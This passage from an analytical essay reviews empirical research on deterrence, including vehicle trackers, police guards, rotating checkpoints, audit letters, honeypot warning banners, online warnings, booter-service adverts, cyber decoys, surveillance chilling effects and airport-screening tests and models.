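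LoJack also led to more arrests. The arrest rate for thefts of cars with a tracker was about three times as high as for other thefts, and by the time of NBER's summary police had used the signals to break up 53 of those workshops. Some of the fall in theft must therefore have come from thieves being in jail and stolen parts having fewer buyers. The American experience is good evidence that hidden, sparse coverage can protect everyone, but it doesn't show deterrence without interception, because anyone who stole a car with a tracker had a high chance of being caught.

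In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had LoJack and avoid them. Ford agreed to put the device into certain models at no charge, but only in four states. The scheme began with the Windstar in Jalisco in 2001 and eventually covered nine models. Ford's dealers advertised each new model in the local media. Although the device was hidden, anyone who followed the publicity knew that a new Windstar in Guadalajara had one and that a Windstar in a state outside the scheme did not.

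Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used Mexican insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004, together with sales figures for each model in each state. He compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, allowing for the age of the cars and for trends in each state. He avoided comparing protected cars with unprotected ones because thieves might have switched to the unprotected cars, making the comparison misleading.

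The risk of theft for protected cars fell by 48 per cent, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. In states without LoJack, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, which offset 18 per cent of the reduction. There was no clear rise in thefts of other models, either in the LoJack states or outside them. Thieves supplying parts for a particular Ford had little use for a different car, and stealing the right one in another state took more effort.

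| | United States | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Could thieves tell which cars had a tracker? | No | Yes, from the model and the state |
| Cars with a tracker | Same risk as their neighbours | Thefts down 48% |
| Cars without one in the same area | Thefts down | No clear change |
| Cars elsewhere | Smaller fall in the rest of the state | Thefts of the same models up |

The comparison supports strategic ambiguity, since hidden coverage protected the neighbours while publicised coverage sent some thieves to other owners. But the publicised trackers prevented about 97 thefts a year, even after subtracting the displaced ones. Protecting known targets can therefore reduce total crime rather than only displace it, at least where the criminal's alternatives are worse.

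The Mexican estimate assumes that nothing else changed the theft risk of those models in those states when LoJack arrived. The records also cover only insured cars, though Gonzalez-Navarro argues that this should not distort the change over time.

Half of the thefts continued, even though the company says police recover 90 per cent of stolen LoJack cars within 24 hours, compared with an eventual recovery rate of 48 per cent for stolen cars in Mexico. Some thieves may not have seen the advertisements. Others may have wanted a car for only a few hours, to rob a bank or carry out a kidnapping, so the prospect of losing it the next day would not have deterred them.

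### Guards outside synagogues

In July 1994 a bomb at the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires killed 85 people and wounded more than 300. A week later the government posted police at every Jewish and Muslim building in the country, guarding the Jewish ones around the clock. The officers were there to prevent another bombing, but they also stood within sight of cars parked on the street.

Police normally go where crime is high, which can make it look as if police cause crime. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) saw that they could avoid this problem because the government had posted police on blocks with a Jewish institution for a reason unrelated to car theft. In *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, they counted car thefts on each block in three neighbourhoods from April to December 1994 and compared the blocks that had a Jewish institution with those that had none.

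Car thefts fell by about 75 per cent on the guarded blocks, but did not change appreciably outside the narrow area where the police stood. A policeman at the door of a synagogue protected the cars on his own block, but thieves evidently did not conclude that the whole neighbourhood had become riskier for them.

Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) re-examined the study and questioned whether the unguarded blocks were a fair comparison. Some of the officers sent to the guarded blocks came from unguarded ones, and thieves may have moved from the guarded blocks to the unguarded ones. Either change would raise thefts on the unguarded blocks and make the guards look more effective than they were.

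Displacement would also be very hard to detect in data like these. Suppose 40 guarded blocks have ten thefts a month between them, and 800 unguarded blocks have 200. If the guards push eight of the ten thefts onto the unguarded blocks, thefts on guarded blocks fall by 80 per cent, while the average unguarded block goes from 0.25 thefts a month to 0.26. That increase would be too small to notice, even though the total number of thefts would be unchanged. The study is strong evidence that thieves avoid stealing cars in front of police, but much weaker evidence that they don't steal them elsewhere instead.

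The guards were there to protect against bombers, and a study of car thefts cannot measure how many bombers they deterred. The study does suggest that a fixed, visible guard gives little protection beyond the place he is guarding, even against people with no special commitment to their crime.

### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

Unlike a car thief in Buenos Aires, who could see the policeman before deciding whether to steal, a drunk driver usually can't see a checkpoint until he reaches it and has to guess from past trips where it will be. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) worked with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan to test whether a moving checkpoint works better than a fixed one.

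The trial covered 183 police stations in 11 districts, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, an account by the research centre J-PAL. The researchers randomly chose 123 stations to run breath-test checkpoints. The other 60 received no instructions or extra resources. Some of the 123 always set up at the best location, and others rotated among three. The researchers also randomly varied how often each station ran its checkpoint.

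Rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, though they may have had a small benefit. The results cover a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it, according to the trial's registry entry, Banerjee (2017). *Neighborhood*, a summary by the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP), gives larger falls of 29 to 30 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

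Banerjee and colleagues attribute the difference to what drivers learned. They model the driver's choice of route as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines must choose between playing the one that has paid best so far and trying another to learn more about it. A driver who meets a checkpoint on the main road tries a back road the next time. He keeps using the back road if the checkpoint never moves, but a rotating checkpoint may turn up there too, so no route stays safe for long.

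Suppose each of three routes passes one possible checkpoint site, and the police run a checkpoint on three random nights a week. If the site is fixed, a driver who has learned its position faces no risk on the other two routes. If it rotates, he has a 14 per cent chance of meeting the checkpoint on a given night, whichever route he takes (3/7 × 1/3), or 5 per cent if the police run only one a week. This fits CEBCP's report that rotating checkpoints did better at two or three a week than at one.

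Based on their estimates of how quickly drivers learn, the researchers calculated that half of the checks should take place on roads with less drink-driving, to stop drivers from avoiding the checks by taking detours. This would look inefficient if judged by arrests, because at the start of a crackdown the worst road has the most drunk drivers to catch.

In a later version of the paper, from August 2024, Banerjee and colleagues also consider the opposite policy. If drivers learn slowly, the police can work intensively at the worst site and leave before detours become common. The better choice therefore depends on how fast offenders learn. The theory of random crackdowns leaves this out because it assumes that drivers know when a crackdown is under way.

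The trial can't fully separate deterrence from interception, since a checkpoint also takes some drunk drivers off the road. CEBCP also mentions signs that daytime accidents rose where the checkpoints rotated, so some dangerous driving may have moved to other hours. Even so, the contrast between fixed and rotating sites is the best experimental evidence here for strategic ambiguity. Drivers in both groups knew about the crackdown or could find out, but only those near a fixed site could learn how to avoid it.

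### Letters that threaten an audit

Tax authorities can test the effect of a threat alone by sending letters to some taxpayers and not others. In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod studied 1,724 randomly selected Minnesota taxpayers. In 1995, the state sent them a letter saying that the returns they were about to file would be "closely examined".

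Taxpayers on low and middle incomes who received the letter increased their payments on average compared with those who received none, which suggests that some had been cheating. The effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade, such as the self-employed and farmers. A threat to examine returns changes little for employees whose wages the tax office already knows, because they have little income they could hide.

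Most people took the letter as a reason to be honest, but Blumenthal and colleagues found that the income wealthy taxpayers reported fell sharply relative to the comparison group. They suggest that a wealthy taxpayer treats an audit as a negotiation in which his return is the opening offer, so he reports a lower figure if he expects the examiner to push it up.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) ran a larger experiment with over 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. In the first year, tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately audited none of the others. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected taxpayers from both halves, and varied the probability of an audit stated in the letters.

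*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* gives an evasion rate of 0.3 per cent on income that an employer, bank or other third party also reports to the government, and 37 per cent on income that only the taxpayer reports. Since third parties report 95 per cent of all income, overall evasion is about 2 per cent (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 37).

That result undermines a popular argument for weak checks, that a tiny risk of being caught must be a strong deterrent because most people pay most of their tax even though audits are rare in most countries. The audit rate is a poor guide to the risk of detection, because a computer compares the employer's figure with the taxpayer's whether or not anyone audits the return. Most Danes were honest about their wages because a lie would almost certainly have failed. They hid more than a third of the income that was only weakly checked.

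The audits and letters still had an effect. People audited in the first year reported substantially more of their own income in the second, which Kleven and colleagues take as a sign that the audits had raised their estimate of the risk. The threat letters also increased reported income, and more so when they stated a higher probability of audit, so people evidently believed the stated figure.

The Minnesota letter promised an examination, and the Danish letters announced audit probabilities far higher than taxpayers normally face. Neither experiment tested the threat that weak checks rely on, which is a small chance of being caught. A taxpayer who responds to a credible promise of an audit may ignore a reminder that officials audit a few returns each year.

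An audit that misses hidden income may make people less honest afterwards. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied the share of undeclared income that an audit found. Participants became more honest after effective audits and less honest after ineffective ones, and those who had been fairly honest before reacted most. The stakes in a laboratory are small, but an attacker whose accomplice gets a knife past a checkpoint should react as participants did to an ineffective audit.

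### How far these offenders resemble a committed attacker

Most people in these studies stood to make a modest gain from offending and could easily do without it. A man who drives home drunk saves the price of a taxi. If he values that at 1 and the loss of his licence and reputation at 50, the expected-utility rule implies that he will accept at most about a 2 per cent chance of being caught. Even a rotating checkpoint once a week should therefore deter him if he judges the risk correctly. It would not deter a terrorist willing to accept a 91 per cent chance.

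Violent people and people with criminal records can also be deterred. More than half of vehicle thefts in Mexico are committed at gunpoint, yet LoJack halved thefts of protected Fords. In the United States, Loughran, Brame and colleagues used data from a project that followed more than 1,300 serious young offenders for seven years after conviction. Their paper, *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, also found a link between offending and the perceived threat of punishment. But an armed car thief wants money and can get it from another car or another crime, while someone who wants to destroy a particular government building would accept fewer substitutes.

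The studies also estimate how many offences were prevented but provide little evidence about how determined the remaining offenders were, and those offenders matter most for security. Preventing 48 per cent of car thefts is an excellent result for an insurer, but if the same share of 20 would-be bombers gave up, about ten would still try. The people with the least to gain or the most to lose would drop out first, leaving a more determined group.

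A sparse network of trackers is more likely to catch a professional thief, who keeps stealing cars, than someone who needs only one car for a single bombing. If 2 per cent of cars have trackers, the bomber runs a 2 per cent risk of taking one of them, and he may not mind if police find the car afterwards. But he has had less chance to learn the real risk of being caught than a driver who travels the same roads every weekend, so he may overestimate the defence for longer.

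The wealthy Minnesotans may be the closest match to attackers in one respect, since they had money, skilled advice and time to plan. They responded to the warning by changing how they dealt with the examiner, and they reported less income.

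## Experiments with warnings and surveillance notices online

Researchers can assign online warnings at random, as tax authorities did with their letters, but an on-screen warning can appear seconds before the act it is meant to deter.

### Banners on computers that intruders have already entered

A *honeypot* is a decoy that attracts intruders so that its owner can watch them. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) used 86 honeypot computers in one experiment and 502 in another. Some showed a warning banner to anyone who broke in, and the others showed none. Intruders broke in 1,058 times in the smaller experiment and 3,768 times in the larger.

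The banner significantly shortened break-ins, but it did not make intruders leave at once or make break-ins less frequent. Both first and repeated break-ins were shorter, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which an offender lowers his risk by doing less rather than stopping.

The effect on repeated break-ins was weaker on computers with a lot of bandwidth. The expected-utility rule would predict this, because an intruder can do more with a fast connection, such as flood other people's websites with traffic, and so has more to gain by staying.

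These intruders had already shown some determination by breaking in, though they may not have cared which computer they entered. They saw the banner only once they were inside, so the experiments can't show whether a notice would have stopped them from trying. A shorter visit helps a defender if the intruder needs hours to find what he wants, but not if he can copy a password file in two minutes.

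Later experiments measured what intruders did during their visits. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, by Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, was a randomised trial of whether a surveillance message changed the commands intruders typed. Testa, Maimon and colleagues examined commands for moving around the system and commands for changing who may use a file. They also compared intruders who had administrator access with those who did not, according to the commentary *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research* (2017). The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports that the banner had no significant effect on the chance that intruders would use either kind of command. The banner also did not affect how much intruders with administrator access moved around.

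Reviewing this work in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) conclude that banners shorten break-ins without reducing their number. They also mention the serious criticism that the experiments could not distinguish people from automated programs. Programs cannot be frightened, so if many intruders were programs, the results understate the effect on people. But an unexpected banner might also disrupt a program and end its visit early, which would look like deterrence even though nobody had read the warning.

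### Warnings to people looking for illegal sexual images

In *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (2022), Prichard and colleagues tested warnings on people before they entered a website. The site was fake and claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, which some research suggests can lead people towards illegal material. The researchers used it because they could not offer real images of child abuse. They randomly assigned 419 people who tried to visit the site to five groups. One group went straight to the landing page. The other four each saw a different message first, about harm to viewers, harm to victims, the ability of police to trace internet addresses, or the possible illegality of the material. The researchers then counted how many people clicked to enter.

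*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* used the same kind of site to compare a legal threat with messages that encouraged people to seek help. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* used a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The warning said that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18.

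| Warning | People in the trial | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, police tracing or illegality | 419 | 73% | 48–62%, depending on the message |
| Legal threat or offer of help | 474 | About 75% | 35–47%, depending on the message |
| Illegality of sharing images | 528 | 60% | 43% for one version |

The 43 per cent figure comes from CrimeSolutions, which reports a statistically significant difference from the unwarned group. These are large effects for a few words on a screen, but counting only the people who left overstates them, because a quarter or more of the unwarned visitors left too. In the trial with 419 people, the best message cut entries by about a third, though Moneva and Leukfeldt say it halved them.

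The messages that offered help are the most informative about deterrence, because their results fell in the same range as those of the legal threat, 35 to 47 per cent. Some visitors may have taken any message as a sign that somebody was watching. Others may have felt ashamed, or lost interest once there was an extra step. A fall in entries after a warning therefore does not show that the warning made visitors think detection was more likely.

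Most of these visitors were probably casual, looking for something that was easy to find elsewhere. The trials measured only whether they entered one site, so they would have missed any who left and opened another.

The reThink chatbot reached people who were searching for illegal material. Pornhub, a large pornography site, introduced it in the United Kingdom in March 2022. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*, Pornhub's owner keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned search terms. A search for one of them brought up a warning and the chatbot, which directed users to Stop It Now, a confidential service.

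*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times up to August 2023. Users asked for more information about the service 1,656 times, or about once in every 1,700 appearances, and clicked through to its website 490 times. In slides on the same evaluation, Scanlan and colleagues say that 46 people who contacted the helpline had used the chatbot.

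The effect on searches was much larger. The NWG Network, a British child-protection charity, reports that searches for sexual videos of children fell significantly, and that one warning was enough to stop them in 82 per cent of the sessions with a warning. A session is a single period of use, so the figure does not account for people who came back the next day or went to another site.

The evaluation also had no randomly chosen group that searched for the same terms without a warning. Some people would have searched only once anyway, and others may have stopped because a banned term was useless to them. The evaluation is good evidence that the warnings reduced open searching on Pornhub, but much weaker evidence of how many people gave up looking for the material.

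### Police adverts for people who want to buy an attack

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game, and many wrongly believe the attacks are legal.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters and told them that booter attacks were illegal. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured the effect with honeypots that imitate the servers booters misuse to bounce traffic at their victims. They compared attacks on British targets with attacks on American ones because gamers in the two countries share a language and many online communities.

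During 2017 attacks were rising in both countries, with trend-line slopes of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, at a cost of only a few thousand pounds, the US slope rose to 6.8 and the UK slope fell to −0.1. Attacks in the UK did not start growing again until August.

This result is impressive, but it comes from one country and one campaign. A British court sentenced a 19-year-old for his part in a booter in the same month that the adverts began, and police in several countries shut down Webstresser, then the largest booter, in April 2018. According to Moneva and Leukfeldt, British officers were also visiting potential offenders at home during the campaign, so the adverts were not tested on their own.

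Collier and colleagues suggest that the adverts undermined a common belief that buying an attack was harmless and practically legal. They do not think they observed deterrence in the classical sense, in which offenders recalculate their risks. In their view, the growth in attacks came mainly from new customers, and these were the people the adverts put off. The two explanations differ less under the expected-utility rule, because someone who learns that an act is a crime also learns that he has something to lose. But a warning of this kind can't do much to deter someone who already knows the law.

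Dutch police later organised similar adverts in six countries. Moneva and Leukfeldt used the same data source to evaluate seven campaigns from 2021 and 2022. They estimated how far attacks in each country with adverts departed from the trend in six other European countries without them.

Five of the seven campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 per cent during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30 per cent during one of the two Dutch campaigns. The adverts are unlikely to have caused both changes. Each comparison group contained only three or four countries, so a large local event in any one of them could distort the result.

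The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. In Sweden, for example, the standard error makes the data compatible with anything from a fall of about 23 per cent to a rise of about 38 per cent. Adverts shown in one country do not reach customers abroad who attack targets there. In records from one booter, 48 per cent of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that were typical, adverts that persuaded one Dutch customer in five to give up would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by only about 10 per cent.

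Some of the European adverts appealed to social disapproval by asking gamers why they would spoil a game for their friends, whereas all the British ones were deterrent. This difference might help explain the weaker results, but the absence of home visits might explain them equally well.

### Shutting down booters and setting up fake ones

Police have also tried more forceful measures. Collier and colleagues found that publicity about court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. Closing the booter Webstresser reduced attacks worldwide by about 21 per cent for three weeks, although attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge for Dutch police involvement. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests, and attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. These falls can't be attributed to deterrence alone, because closing a booter removes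 the means of attack as well as frightening customers.

In a larger operation that began in December 2022, police seized 49 domains, then 13 more in May 2023. The National Crime Agency also ran fake booters. Visitors who registered for an account saw a police warning instead of a menu of attacks. In March 2023 the agency announced that the fake sites existed. The announcement created strategic ambiguity for buyers, who now had a reason to suspect any booter they didn't know.

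Vu, Kristoff and colleagues found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that the December seizures coincided with a 20 to 40 per cent fall in attacks, which lasted six weeks at most. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so the seizures may not explain the whole fall. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, but with 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. The seizures in May had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

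People on hacking forums seemed more worried. In earlier years they had mostly mocked the police for lacking skill, but now some warned each other about fake sites and said that arrest had become more likely. Vu and colleagues consider this a real change in perceived risk, though the evidence is a small number of posts. Yet the two largest booters survived both rounds of seizures. Attacks recovered despite the greater worry on forums, perhaps because the customers who buy the most were the least worried.

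### Professional testers who were told about decoys

Most people in these studies had little skill or commitment. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, instead describes an experiment with professional red teamers, whom organisations pay to break into their networks and find weaknesses. The experiment varied both whether decoys were present and whether participants were told about them.

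Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 testers, who each spent a day attacking a private copy of a simulated network with 50 real computers. For about half of the testers, the network also contained 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but that nobody could break into. Some testers in each half also read in their instructions that "There may be deception on the network", which was a bluff for those whose network had no decoys.

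| | Neither | Sentence only | Decoys only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful break-ins they reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected uses of a well-known attack on real computers, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |

The decoys slowed the testers down. Just over half of the commands that named a particular computer were aimed at decoys, and testers with decoys on their network reported significantly fewer successes than those without. Six testers with decoys copied valuable files from the network, compared with 13 without, but this difference was just short of statistical significance.

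Testers given the sentence alone reported 43 per cent fewer break-ins on average, but individual results varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Some testers believed the bluff. One complained that the network was "filled with deception" and that he had spent most of the day on false trails, though there were no decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the bluff did not work well because the simulated network lacked many of the faults that an attacker on a real network could mistake for traps.

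When there were real decoys, telling the testers about them seemed to help the defender. Informed testers used the well-known attack least, and 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the uninformed. But they set off their first decoy alarm sooner, after about 12 minutes instead of 21, and set off more alarms in total. Many appear to have gone looking for the deception. In an earlier pilot, testers who were told specifically to expect decoys started more slowly, so testers may be more cautious after a specific warning and more curious after a vague one.

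Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and he also mistook several real computers for fakes. This supports the case for announcing that a defence exists while hiding where it is. The evidence is weaker than the number of favourable comparisons suggests, because Ferguson-Walter and colleagues tested many outcomes and left out most of those that showed no significant difference.

The study also provides little evidence on whether an attacker would stay away, because the testers were paid to attack, faced no punishment and could not choose another target. Nor were the decoys a weak check, since every tester who had them on his network set off an alarm before reporting a successful break-in to a real computer. The experiment shows that skilled people who go ahead regardless waste effort when they know about a trap they can't locate. The bluff, which is the closest match to a weak check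 with a strong reputation, produced the least reliable result.

### Readers and searchers who had done nothing wrong

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked about the agency's internet surveillance. Millions of people learned at about the same time, without any notice on their screens, that the government might be able to see what they read. Lawyers call it a *chilling effect* when fear of surveillance discourages people from doing something lawful.

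Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by about 20 per cent after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, and their trend changed from rising to falling. Comparison articles on other subjects did not show a similar drop. Almost everyone who reads an encyclopaedia article about al-Qaeda is a student, a journalist or simply curious, so nearly all those who stopped reading were harmless.

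The timing allows another explanation. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had drawn attention to terrorism less than two months before the disclosures, and some of that interest would have faded by summer anyway. Comparison articles on unrelated subjects cannot correct for this. Page counts also cannot show whether readers were afraid or had moved on to other news.

Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches in several countries. People recruited online rated search terms by how much trouble each might cause the searcher. After the disclosures, searches for terms rated as risky fell by a few per cent relative to other searches. Some of the fall was in searches about health, which have nothing to do with national security. Because the study covered many terms and countries, a single news story is less likely to explain the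 result. But Google publishes an index of relative popularity rather than the number of searches, so the data don't show how many people held back, or whether they found the information some other way.

### Whether notices deter the wrong people

Lawful users do not seem to have reacted more strongly, in proportion, than offenders. Warnings cut entries to the fake pornography sites by between about 15 and 53 per cent, while the Snowden disclosures reduced lawful reading and searching by about 20 per cent at most. The comparison is rough because an on-screen warning is much harder to ignore than a news story.

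A surveillance notice can deter a larger share of dangerous users than of lawful ones and still deter more lawful users in total, because there are so many more of them. Suppose a service has a million lawful users and 100 who intend serious harm. If a general notice discourages 1 per cent of the lawful users and half of the dangerous ones, it deters 10,000 lawful users and 50 dangerous ones. Many of those lawful users lose only a few minutes' reading, but someone who avoids looking up a medical symptom may lose much more.

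The 50 who remain are also likely to be the more dangerous half. The British adverts seem to have deterred new customers, and the banners were less effective on the computers most valuable to an intruder. None of these studies tested a notice on people who had already planned a serious attack and could still call it off.

A service can spare most lawful users the warning by showing it only to people who do something suspicious. On Pornhub, more than 99.8 per cent of sessions never triggered one. If 0.15 per cent of the million lawful users saw the warning and 1 per cent of those gave up, it would discourage 15 of them instead of 10,000. But such a warning also makes probing easy, because a determined user can learn from it which words to avoid next time.

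## Covert tests and simulations of airport and DNA-order screening

Defenders can also test their own screening before an attacker does, by sending undercover testers through an airport checkpoint with mock weapons or bombs. The share of testers the screeners stop is an estimate of the true chance of detection.

### What a covert test leaves out

Testers try to get through a checkpoint whatever the risk, so the checkpoint's score doesn't measure how many terrorists it deters. The score also doesn't show the attacker's own estimate of the risk, q in the expected-utility rule, unless attackers hear about the test.

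If attackers do hear about a covert test, it can change how much the screening deters them, although the test can't measure that effect. Suppose attackers believed that a checkpoint caught 40 per cent of bombs, and then read that it catches 5 per cent. With B at 10 and free preparation, anyone whose L lies between 15 and 190 would have been deterred before the news but would attempt an attack after it.

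The score also depends on what the testers carry. Schneier argues that a gun a passenger has forgotten in his bag is easier to find than one somebody has hidden there. So he does not accept that, because the TSA found 2,212 guns at its checkpoints in 2014, a detection rate of 5 per cent would mean officers had missed more than 40,000 others.

### American test results since 2006

In June 2015 the press reported that screeners had missed about 95 per cent of the mock guns and bombs in tests at many American airports. The figure is unofficial. Roth (2016), then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told the Senate that the detailed results were secret and called them "troubling and disappointing." According to the trade paper Defense Daily, he also told a House subcommittee that the TSA's own covert tests had given very similar results.

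The DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) tested the checkpoints again two years later. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) describes weaknesses in the screeners' performance and equipment but gives no failure rate. Fortune (2017) cites an ABC News source who put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80 per cent.

| Year | Airports | Share missed | Status of the figure |
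|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Newark | 91% | Public |
| 2007 | Los Angeles | 75% | Public |
| 2015 | Many | About 95% | Press reports |
| 2017 | – | About 80% | Unnamed source |
| 2025 | Nationwide | Secret | – |

The two leaked detection rates, 5 per cent in 2015 and 20 per cent in 2017, are too rough to show a trend. Detection rose if both rates are right and the tests were alike, but nobody has published enough about the tests to compare them.

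The latest official results are in a report the inspector general issued on 1 November 2025. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Kristi Noem, then the head of the department, told Congress that it had carried out all the recommendations. In March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this and that the recommendations were still "open and unresolved". According to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*, Senator Chuck Grassley said that GAO could not get the report.

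Keeping a failure rate secret can preserve a checkpoint's reputation, but here the secrecy also kept it from the agency that would have to fix the weakness. Park and Park describe this drawback of obscurity.

If that reputation alone had been deterring many terrorists, some should have tried an attack after the 95 per cent figure was reported in 2015. By 2018, none had tried to bomb an airliner in the United States. Aviation security as a whole may still have deterred them, because they also faced informers, police and other passengers.

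### What catch rate would be enough

Schneier considers a 5 per cent catch rate too low to deter attackers, but he would accept a checkpoint that misses 20 per cent of weapons. He wants screening good enough to dissuade people from planning a plot that depends on evading it. A terrorist caught with a bomb faces detention and the FBI.

If B is 10 and preparation is free, a checkpoint that catches 80 per cent of attackers deters anyone whose L is above 2.5. One that catches 20 per cent deters only those whose L is above 40, and at 5 per cent L must be above 190. Schneier doesn't say where the threshold is between 5 and 80 per cent, and the rate leaked in 2017 is between those two figures.

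His standard suits an attacker who fears prison better than it suits a group that can replace its members. If screening catches 80 per cent of attempts, a group that makes five independent attempts has a 67 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). In practice the attempts would not be independent, because the first arrest would lead investigators to the other members.

Schneier also says that rare, clever terrorists will get around any checkpoint or choose an easier target, while the more common stupid ones will fail against whatever screening is in place. If so, the catch rate matters only for terrorists of middling ability, and he gives no reason to think there are many of them. He would cut airport security back to its level before September 2001 and spend the savings on intelligence and investigation, which work whatever the target. That advice follows more naturally from this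 argument than from the 20 per cent standard.

### A model with 18 layers

The checkpoint is only one of the obstacles a bomber faces. In *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, Stewart and Mueller (2018) estimate how likely he is to get past all of them. They count 18 layers. Twelve come before boarding, such as intelligence, police work and the checkpoint, and four come in flight, such as passengers who fight back. The other two are the chance that the bomb is defective and the chance that the aircraft survives the explosion.

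There are few data on how often each layer stops a plot, so Stewart and Mueller turned verbal judgements into numbers, such as 25 per cent for "probably not". They gave the checkpoint a 30 per cent chance of stopping a bomber, police and FBI work 25 per cent, passengers 25 per cent, and most other security measures 5 per cent or less. They then assumed that the layers work independently and multiplied the chances of getting past each one. Their rates, grouped into stages, give the following results.

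| Stage | Chance of getting past it | Chance of getting past everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers before boarding | 31% | 31% |
| Passengers, crew and officers on board | 70% | 21% |
| The bomb works | 65% | 14% |
| The aircraft is lost | 50% | 7% |

Stewart and Mueller conclude that existing measures reduce the risk from a determined terrorist group by 93.1 per cent, which leaves the group about one chance in 14 of succeeding. But two of the layers they count are luck and engineering rather than security measures, and without those two the group's chance would be 21 per cent. Screening is still partly responsible for faulty bombs if, as Jenkins argues, it pushes bombers towards small and unreliable devices.

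For a lone attacker, the estimated reduction is 97.9 per cent. Stewart and Mueller assume that police are less likely to notice him beforehand than a group, but that the checkpoint is more likely to catch him, and these two differences almost cancel out. He is less likely to succeed than a group because they also assume that his bomb has an 80 per cent chance of being defective, compared with 35 per cent for a group's.

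Changing one layer barely alters the overall reduction. If the checkpoint's rate is cut from 30 per cent to the 5 per cent of the 2015 tests, the reduction is still 90.6 per cent, and with no checkpoint effect it is 90.1 per cent. On these numbers, the worst test results raise a bomber's chance of success only from about 7 to 9 per cent.

The estimate is a product of 18 factors, so an error in most of them alone changes it little, but an error common to many layers changes it more. Halving all the rates before boarding doubles the bomber's chance of success to 14 per cent. Help from an airport insider, which defeats several layers at once, would instead raise it to about 12 per cent. A skilled group might also be better than average at beating every layer, and assuming that the layers are independent would then underestimate its chance.

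### How the model treats deterrence

The 93.1 per cent reduction applies only to terrorists who have already decided to go ahead, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about deterrence. Stewart and Mueller also estimate a deterrence rate for each layer, again by judgement rather than from observations of terrorists giving up. Including these rates raises the reduction to over 98 per cent. Stewart and Mueller say the deterrence rates are quite similar to the rates at which the layers disrupt attacks. If the two were identical for the first 16 layers, 79 per cent of would-be bombers would be deterred and the total reduction would be 98.5 per cent.

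The Cato Institute's one-in-50 chance of a successful bombing comes from this model and matches the 98 per cent figure, so it appears to include deterrence already. Using it to explain why a group stays away would count deterrence twice. A group deciding whether to attack should consider its chance of success if it tries, which is about one in 14. That is still well below the 25 to 75 per cent range that Martonosi and Barnett assumed for the lowest chance of success terrorists would accept, so it should deter a group that knows its odds.

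Deterrence matters more when Stewart and Mueller compare costs and benefits. They estimate that a successful bombing would cost $25 billion and that the chance of an undeterred attacker appearing is 15 per cent a year. Removing the checkpoint and its document checkers would raise the attacker's chance of success by 3.5 percentage points. Keeping them is therefore worth 0.15 × 0.035 × $25 billion, or $131 million a year. They cost about $900 million, so the return is 15 cents on the dollar, which is below the minimum of 33 cents that Stewart and Mueller would accept to allow for caution about terrorism.

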